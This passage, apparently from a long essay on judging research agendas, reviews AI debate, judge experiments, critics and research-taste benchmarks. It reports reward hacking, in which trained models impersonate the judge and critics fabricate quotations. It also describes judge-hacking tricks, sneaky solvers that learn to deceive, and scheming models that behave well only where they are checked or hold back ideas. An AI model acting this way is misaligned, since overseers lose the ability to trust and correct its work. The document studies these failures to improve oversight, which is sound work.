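One solution is to require an argument that leaves nothing to search for. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with moderate work, even against a liar who does vastly more. The original theory assumed the honest side could do exponential work, which roughly doubles each time the problem grows by one unit. For a problem of size 50, that can mean 2^50 steps, or about a million billion, compared with 2,500 if the number of steps grows with the square of the size. The new method also works for AI systems that behave partly at random, which the halving method couldn't handle.

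Obfuscation fails under these rules because Alice must write out her full argument, down to steps that a person can judge. Bob can then go through the steps in about the time she took to write them. In the prime number example, she would have to list every possible factor separately, and she could never finish.

Even honest authors have to write everything out, although the judge checks only one step. In the software example, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For an agenda, this would mean spelling out all 20 steps and the support for each. That is reasonable for a proof or an experiment, but not for steps that rest on tacit knowledge.

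### Making the author find the flaw

Prover-estimator debate lets the author leave most of the argument unwritten, as in the original kind of debate, but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice is the prover, who defends an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
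3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until what remains is small enough for the judge to settle.

Alice's initial reward depends on how much Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. In each later round, she gains points if Bob's new estimates show that his previous one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they show the opposite. The size of the gain or loss depends on how far off he was. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates.

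In the prime number debate, Alice again claims that x is prime. Bob has run the quick test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0 and she gets no starting reward. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob doesn't know which range contains the factor, but he no longer needs to. He says that exactly one of her ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true.

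Alice now has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If she can't find the factor either, she can only pick a range at random and bet, say, that 90% is too low. Suppose the truth about that range then came out. Nine times out of ten it would be empty and she would gain 0.1, but once in ten times it would contain the factor and she would lose 0.9. On average she would gain

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

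If Alice hides the factor again by dividing her chosen range into ten, Bob gives each smaller range a 99% chance of being empty, and the most she can gain by betting that his probability is too low falls to 0.01. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice because she has to know where the flaw is to gain from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a strategy that always produces probabilities Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, and that it takes only somewhat more computing power than hers.

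The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find that strategy. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which requires already knowing the answers the debate is supposed to find. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar Bob. The bound on his computing power also grows rapidly with the number of subclaims in each round, with a factor of about 4,000 for four subclaims and about 70 billion for twelve. A trained model might need far less computing power, but the theory guarantees that a reasonable amount is enough only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

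An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. If he gives a low probability to a true claim, he can stay consistent by giving low probabilities to its parts as well, until the judge proves him wrong. If he switches to accurate estimates, they will contradict his earlier ones. The stakes rise each round, so Alice gains more when he is caught than she has lost by then.

### Stable and unstable arguments

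Alice's victory depends on a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Suppose all of her subclaims are true, and somebody raises doubts about them, so that each has a probability of at most ε of being false. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is then at most

ρ × ε,

however the doubts about different subclaims are connected. A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

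In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion would require a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to be wrong, so the argument has a ρ of 4. The table compares it with two other arguments, whose values are calculated from the same definition.

| Sound argument | ρ | Largest possible doubt about the conclusion if each part is 5% doubtful |
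|---|---|---|
| 20 separate reasons, any one of which is enough | 1 | 5% |
| A majority of studies, two-thirds of which agree | 4 | 20% |
| A chain of 20 steps, all of which are needed | 20 | 100% |

The 100% in the last row applies when exactly one of the 20 steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each step is then 95% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certain to fail. A dishonest Bob can use this against a correct chain by saying that the conclusion is false and giving every step a 95% chance of being true. Each estimate is no more than five points from the truth, so Alice gains very little by correcting any of them. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument also says that one of the steps is wrong but he can't tell which, so the judge can't distinguish the two cases.

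Brown-Cohen and colleagues prioritise safety here. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat a bad argument, but a correct argument may also lose. Their theorem covers the 20-step chain, which has a ρ of 20, but the reward for honesty is then so small that training becomes very slow. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 64 debates for a ρ of 4 and 8,000 for a ρ of 20.

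The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. That definition limited the changes in each subclaim's probability given the others, whereas the corrected one looks at each subclaim on its own. In the 20-step chain, each step on its own is 95% likely to be true, but if the first 19 are true, the last is false. The corrected definition counts this as a small change to the steps, so a stable argument has to withstand it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it in the version of July 2026.

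The condition most clearly rules out mathematical proofs, since a single false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. Many arguments for research agendas fit neither category, because they depend on every step, as a proof does, but no computer can check them. In the simplified map of the case for MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, all four premises are necessary, so ρ is 4, and 10% doubt about each premise allows up to 40% doubt about the conclusion. If each premise were enough on its own to justify the work, the doubt could not exceed 10%.

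An author can sometimes fix this, because Alice needs only one stable way of breaking up her claim. For example, she might cite five separate experiments in which AI models hid their goals, instead of deriving from theory, in ten steps, that they can. An author whose agenda is about systems that don't exist yet may have no such experiments. Besides a stable breakdown, Alice also needs to know the right answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and few researchers know that about the premises of their own agenda.

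The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions. It means that AIs trained this way should learn to answer correctly most of the time, which is part of what a developer needs for the second claim in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, that an AI good at debating is mostly honest. A funder who stages one debate about one agenda gets no such assurance, because the better side may still lose that debate. Neither funder nor developer can rely on the result if the judge gets the last question wrong, which is why researchers have tested debate on real judges.

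## What experiments show about judges who lack expertise

Even when the honest side of a debate has a winning argument, the judge may not recognise it. To measure how often judges do recognise it, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. A funder who has only the applicant's proposal to read is also in much the same position.

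### Stories the judge has not read

In the earliest experiments, debates of one or two turns failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) mentions two such studies from 2022. Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and to judge. The debaters read a science fiction story and defended two answers to a hard question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and short quotations marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but they lost a small part of their score for every extra round.

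Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In consultancies, 52% of errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% arose because the honest debater missed an important argument or quotation. More skilful experts would hide evidence better in a consultancy, but they would miss fewer important arguments and quotations in a debate. Judges also caused some errors by stopping after one round, or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer their latest reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, however, debate was no better than consultancy.

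In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) strengthened AI debaters' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and using the one that a model rated most persuasive. On similar questions, people were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who could read the stories had scored 89% in earlier work. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions. With AI judges, greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate in debates, where it helped the truthful side more, but less accurate with consultants.

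These judges lacked only facts, and they could trust every verified quotation. In that respect they were like an evaluator who hasn't read the literature on a subject, not one who lacks the concepts to understand it.

### Questions the judge can see in full

Kenton and colleagues tried debate on nine tasks with AI models as judges. In six of them the judge could see everything the debaters could, so the debaters' only advantage was being better at, for example, mathematics or logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but on the six where nothing was hidden, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

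Another of their experiments is more like grant funding, because applicants also choose what to argue for. When a single AI adviser chose which answer to argue for, the judge was as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one. When a second AI argued against the first one's choice, the judge caught wrong answers much more often and did only slightly worse on right ones.

Human judges also have opinions of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it to judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two AIs, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Among people who accepted the consensus, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the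 difference was less than 5 points, which could be chance.

Consultancy hurt the judges' calibration more than their accuracy. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

The counts that Rahman and colleagues report also show how good a lone adviser must be to match a debate. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If an adviser is right in a share r of cases, the judge's accuracy should be about

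0.84r + 0.37(1 − r),

which reaches debate's 70% when r is about 0.7. Believing the adviser every time wouldn't lower that threshold, because the judge would then be right exactly as often as the adviser. Few funders could say that 70% of applicants are right about why their research will matter.

### Ten subjects few people know

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges in a situation closer to that of an evaluator outside their field. The 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. In the main condition, each person read one debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued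 both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from chance and finished only a little above it. Each of the experiment's five conditions had about a hundred people, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

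Some participants answered a different question from the one they had read about. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the increase was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because this group did about as well as the people who answered the question under debate. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. An evaluator should not assume that one good debate about an agenda has prepared them to judge its next claim.

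In all four experiments with human judges, accuracy was nine or ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, although the level of accuracy varied widely between experiments.

| Experiment | What the debaters had and the judges lacked | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources on COVID-19 | 60% | 70% |
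| Carro and colleagues | The knowledge of a large AI model | 49% | 58% |

AI judges did not benefit in the same way in the study by Carro and colleagues. Most already knew the answers when no false beliefs were planted in them, so debate had little to add. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the judges to hold particular beliefs, half of them false, two of the five commercial models improved significantly. A developer who wants to replace human judges with cheaper AI can't assume that results with people apply to AI judges.

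### Tricks that sway the judge

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's habits of thought, which researchers call judge hacking. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on people, using 68 generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a trick, such as speaking at greater length, using technical jargon, slipping in logical fallacies, or playing on people's tendency to cling to what they heard first. Half the tricks supported the true accusation and half the false one.

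Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which of them work. Liu and colleagues had also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models, and kept it only if the trick swayed at least one model and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of tricks selected to work, and a writer who merely likes jargon may gain less. But training an AI against an AI judge selects tricks in a similar way, so the screening is realistic for judge hacking.

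The 30% of participants who could say which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. Both findings are correlations, and careful readers may simply do better at everything. Still, they are some reason to ask judges to write down which piece of evidence they based their verdict on.

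Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two, so some or all of the difference may be due to one pair being harder rather than to speaking order.

### Training against a judge

Researchers had asked for the tricks in the detective debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI learns by itself when a judge's verdict is its reward. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

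When the AI argued alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions eventually got worse. The AI learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic whose reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

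(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points is a small gain, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, while without a critic it fell. That matters more in practice, because a developer with no correct answers to compare against can't tell when to stop training.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. They think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of training with debate unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words were enough here, but they also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it routinely made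 up quotations from the solution.

### Juries

One proposed defence against judge hacking is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues attribute the theoretical case for juries to Konstantinos Voudouris and others, who argue that a diverse jury could stop a dishonest debater from winning by exploiting one kind of error. Suppose a trick fools each judge with probability 0.3, and judges it doesn't fool vote correctly. If seven judges react independently, the trick must fool at least four of them, which happens with probability

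35 × 0.3^4 × 0.7^3 + 21 × 0.3^5 × 0.7^2 + 7 × 0.3^6 × 0.7 + 0.3^7 ≈ 0.13.

If the judges share the weakness, so that the trick fools either all of them or none, the probability stays at 0.3. A jury can also do worse than a single judge. A trick that fools 70% of people would fool a majority of seven independent judges 87% of the time.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of small groups deciding by vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after they read a debate. When the more confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Most of that gain came from the debate. Individual judges from the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so weighted voting added about four points. The weighted result is close to the 67% expected in theory from a majority vote of three independent judges with that individual accuracy.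 Verdicts in which people were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

Letting the human judges discuss the debate before answering again did not make them more accurate, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion did harm in some panels of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who disagreed with the majority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion made the panel more accurate. A funding committee may be more like the panel of copies, because its members often have similar training and hear each other's opinions before they vote. It would do well to record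 each member's verdict before the discussion begins.

### When a critic is worth having

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out why debate helps some judges and not others. An AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic of the same ability then said whether it agreed, so neither had to defend a position it thought was wrong. A weaker AI, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers' score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

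The experiment covered five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the solution's author, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no detectable difference.

In each successful pairing, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the full debates and found that judges in the successful pairings had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time. Judges in the unsuccessful pairings had done so 31% and 53% of the time, and otherwise mostly summarised what the critic had said. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these two differences explain the successes.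 The unsuccessful pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge who checked, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In 94 to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. A funder might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique, which is much easier to arrange. Rebuttals may matter more with a weaker judge. In the mathematics experiment, letting the author reply to the critic helped once the researchers had weakened the judge, probably because the critic's made-up claims needed an answer.

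### Letting the experts agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a collaborative search for the crux of a disagreement. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two AI models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model had to defend its original answer in the debate condition but could adopt the other's in the collaborative condition. A weaker AI judge then decided which answer was right.

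The judge was right 62.1% of the time with collaboration and 49.2% with debate, and collaboration did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. Giving the judge two independent reports also worked better than debate, at 57.0%. But the result depends on the judge's ability. In a further test with one of the two pairs of models, the stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

The 62.1% score is weak evidence of how well the judge can judge. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and in the cases the researchers checked, the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so the outcome depended almost entirely on which model gave way. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair, with no discussion, would have scored 64.6%. When both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, no disagreement remained to alert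 the judge. The method also assumes that the models are honest. A funder could use it with two experts who have no stake in the decision, but should ask for their original opinions as well as their joint one.

### Claims with no answer key

Researchers could score all these judges because they had the correct answers. The COVID-19 claims could be checked against scientific sources, the detective stories came with solutions, and the code and mathematics had tests or correct results. Nobody has such an answer for MIRI's claim that basic research can change what kind of advanced AI people build first.

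The experiments with hidden stories probably apply best to a research agenda, because many disputes about an agenda concern papers the evaluator hasn't read. Suppose one side says an experiment found hidden goals in an AI model. The other side can quote the passage where the researchers say they planted those goals. The evaluator can check the quotation in a minute and see why it matters without knowing any theory.

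Steps that depend on unfamiliar concepts are harder to judge. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they present this as a hypothesis. A funder could test it by planting errors in old proposals and checking whether critics find them and whether the panel can tell real objections from invented ones. The existing experiments also provide little evidence about long arguments. Carro and colleagues chose questions that were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, and their debates ran to 600 words at most, which is too short for a 20-step argument and leaves little room for an obfuscated one.

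An expert critic may be no better than the judge at strategic forecasts, such as predicting what AI companies will do. In that case, the condition that Elasky and colleagues identified for a useful debate is not met. Also, one of the two answers in the experiments was always right, whereas two experts debating an agenda may both be wrong about its prospects.

Rhetorical tricks, by contrast, can work even when no one knows the answer. In their study of training, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones when a question has no objective answer. A judge who falls for a trick in such a debate may never find out. Limits on length and separate votes take little effort and don't depend on knowing the answer, so a funder can still use them.

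The closest thing to a trial on a strategic claim is the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project with sceptics and people worried about AI. The project had no outside judge. A panel listening to the arguments might have changed its mind more than the participants did, but the organisers could not have told whether its new view was closer to the truth.

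## Overseeing research and strategy written by AI

AI models now write research plans and argue about them, so an evaluator may receive an agenda written entirely by one AI model and ask another for help judging it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to automate alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow, while AI may soon speed up the development of more powerful AI. His target is an AI that does every intellectual part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

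Reaching that target depends on evaluation, because developers improve a model by telling its good work from its bad. If they can't tell the difference, they may end up with a model that flatters their opinions or cheats on their tests, or with research they don't know how to judge.

### Research that only judgement can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases they watch a number, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. In what he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the other data. Even so, experiments and mathematical proof have brought scientists to agree on a great deal. Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it.

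He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that nobody can check by experiment or formal proof before someone has to judge it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes threat models, overall strategies and critiques of methods that nobody can test yet. Evaluators can only think and argue about such work, and they often still disagree afterwards. Relativity doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Research can also become testable later, as some older ideas about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough to experiment on.

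MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is on Carlsmith's list of conceptual research, since its proofs can't show whether the results would make AI safer.

Carlsmith thinks that building AIs that do research as well as the best humans will mostly take more of the experimental work people already do. These AIs could then run huge numbers of tests on oversight methods, including methods for overseeing conceptual work. Their overseers would only have to recognise research as good as the best experts produce, and philosophers agree much more about which work is good than about which answers are right. Companies that want AI to devise business strategies or cure cancer will also have to evaluate its work, and they will pay for ways to do it.

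He sees limits to this last reassurance. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second attempt if there is a mistake in its argument that a dangerous system is safe. Anthropic (2026) found a similar divide in practice. Its automated alignment researchers increased the rate of experimentation, but the company expected them to find "fuzzier" research much more difficult because progress on it is harder to verify.

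Wei Dai objected that progress in AI capabilities can ultimately be measured objectively, for example by revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only by their own judgement, which may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, and no amount of work on automating alignment would remove that risk. Dai concluded that society needs laws or norms to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith basically agreed. Experiments can show that an alignment method fails on existing models, so judgement isn't the only measure at every stage. But somebody still has to judge whether the result applies to later systems, and Dai's objection holds for that step.

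### What the evaluator knows about the author

Evaluators of human research seldom rely on the text alone. Carlsmith compares them to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. A superintelligent suspect could, so the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Similarly, a funder usually has reason to think that a human researcher was trying to do good work, and can look for honest mistakes in the proposal, but may have no such reason when the researcher is an AI.

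Developers can collect some evidence about how well a model works on problems people can't check. Suppose people can check problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does good work there, that is some evidence that it will do good work on level 3, much as a researcher's track record on smaller questions is evidence about their work on larger ones. This test fails if the model is scheming, because a scheming model can work honestly on whatever it expects people to check. It might also hold back good ideas, and an evaluator who reads only what it submits would never find out. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would help with both problems, and Carlsmith expects automated research to improve these tools, though he isn't sure by how much.

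### Is checking easier than producing?

Plans for overseeing AI often assume that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true of a sudoku, and even more true of a computer-verified proof, since the reader only has to understand the statement it proves. It is much less true when the flaw is an omission.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology, in which two ways of measuring how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal gave results of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers, but the reader thought one of them rested on an unstated false assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith answered that people can probably test such an assumption once an AI points it out. The reader was more worried about an AI that finds nothing wrong, because a person can usually check a claim that an analysis lacks a particular idea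 but can't check a claim that it lacks nothing.

Cheap production also weakens a check that used to work. Suppose an unsound proposal convinces an evaluator 5% of the time and a sound one 50% of the time. Being convinced then multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 10. Now suppose a model writes 50 versions of each proposal and submits the one that a simulated evaluator likes best. If the versions succeed or fail independently and the simulation is accurate, the chance that at least one version of an unsound proposal convinces is

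1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

A sound proposal will almost certainly have a convincing version, but an unsound proposal is nearly as likely to have one, so being convinced now multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by only 1.08. This is because the author can search for the evaluator's weaknesses with almost no effort, not because the evaluator has become more gullible.

Training on human approval is a similar search. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers to reading and programming questions. The models got no better at the tasks, but they got better at convincing people who had limited time, and people approved wrong answers more often.

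### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to measure whether oversight works before anyone has to depend on it. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than some people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the answers. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the two groups' abilities. The non-experts stand in for the evaluator, and the experts supply the correct answers that a real evaluator would lack.

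Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version in 2022. People answered exam questions on specialist subjects, and questions about long texts they had little time to read, while chatting with a model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without its help. The debate experiments with hidden stories use the same design, but with an answer key in place of the experts.

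Carlsmith suggests harder versions. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss the mistakes unaided find them with AI help. For futurism, they could ask about events after the model's training data ends. He doubts any of these methods would let a large team of average crowdworkers evaluate new string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AIs debate it.

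### Critics and readable solutions

A model can also help by listing faults for the evaluator to check. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than hired human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. An evaluator outside their field would find it harder to recognise an invented fault than these programmers did. In the later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics likewise helped where the judge checked their objections.

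Another approach is to train the author to be easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used school mathematics problems and three roles:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model in a helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The same model in a sneaky role earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on these too.

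Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although only the small model had served as a checker during training. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to check. Making solutions more readable meant that the helpful model gained less accuracy than it could have.

The training requires correct answers to decide which role has succeeded, and these are available for school mathematics but not for a research strategy. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to recognize as wrong as training went on, so a developer who uses this method also produces a model that is skilled at deceiving people. The later debate training by Kenton and colleagues doesn't require correct answers, but it carries a similar risk.

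### Choosing experiments

Research taste is the judgement that guides a researcher's open-ended decisions. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which includes choosing the problem, and tactical taste, which includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. Models have made much more measurable progress on tactical taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models plan experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Models and human experts described their experiments, and the same separate AI wrote the code and ran them for everyone, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. At least two of 24 experts attempted each task under the same conditions, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, and the best expert attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Claude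 Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

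The models were less efficient when the researchers hid the scoring rule and the data for checking progress, so that the models had to work out what success meant. On four tasks, Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, and Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. These drops are not statistically significant with so few tasks. The lower figures also probably understate the models' efficiency relative to the experts, who had worked with the scoring rule. But the drops are worth taking seriously because a research agenda comes with no scoring rule.

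Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. Repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.608, and random variation between runs prevents any method from getting below about 0.211. Models have closed half of that gap. A funder could use such predictions to help judge whether anyone is likely to learn something new from a proposed experiment.

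Other studies of prediction compare models with people. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. In 2025 Wen and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two ideas for improving AI systems had worked better in published tests. Unmodified models did no better than chance, but a specially trained system was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64% and human experts scored 49%. In all these cases the experiment is already specified and somebody can run it.

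### Choosing problems

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a decision much closer to a funder's. Experienced researchers rated AI safety research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. Before discussion, estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was only 53%. It rose to 68% for ratings that researchers gave after discussion and with strong confidence. Each rating was compared with those from a different pair, so the rise doesn't just reflect people giving in to their partners. Some researchers had misread a proposal the first time, which discussion can correct.

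Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would choose the preferred option 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, give or take about ten points, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. If these figures measured accuracy, a researcher's preference for a proposal would multiply the odds that it is the better one by 3.3, and the best model's preference would multiply them by 1.5.

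However, the test measures agreement with safety researchers. A model that recognised a mistake most of them share would lose points for it, and selecting clear cases favours people who think like the original raters. The test therefore shows how well a model could stand in for the field's present judgement. A model that imitates that judgement perfectly gives little help to an outside evaluator who distrusts it because the researchers have the same training.

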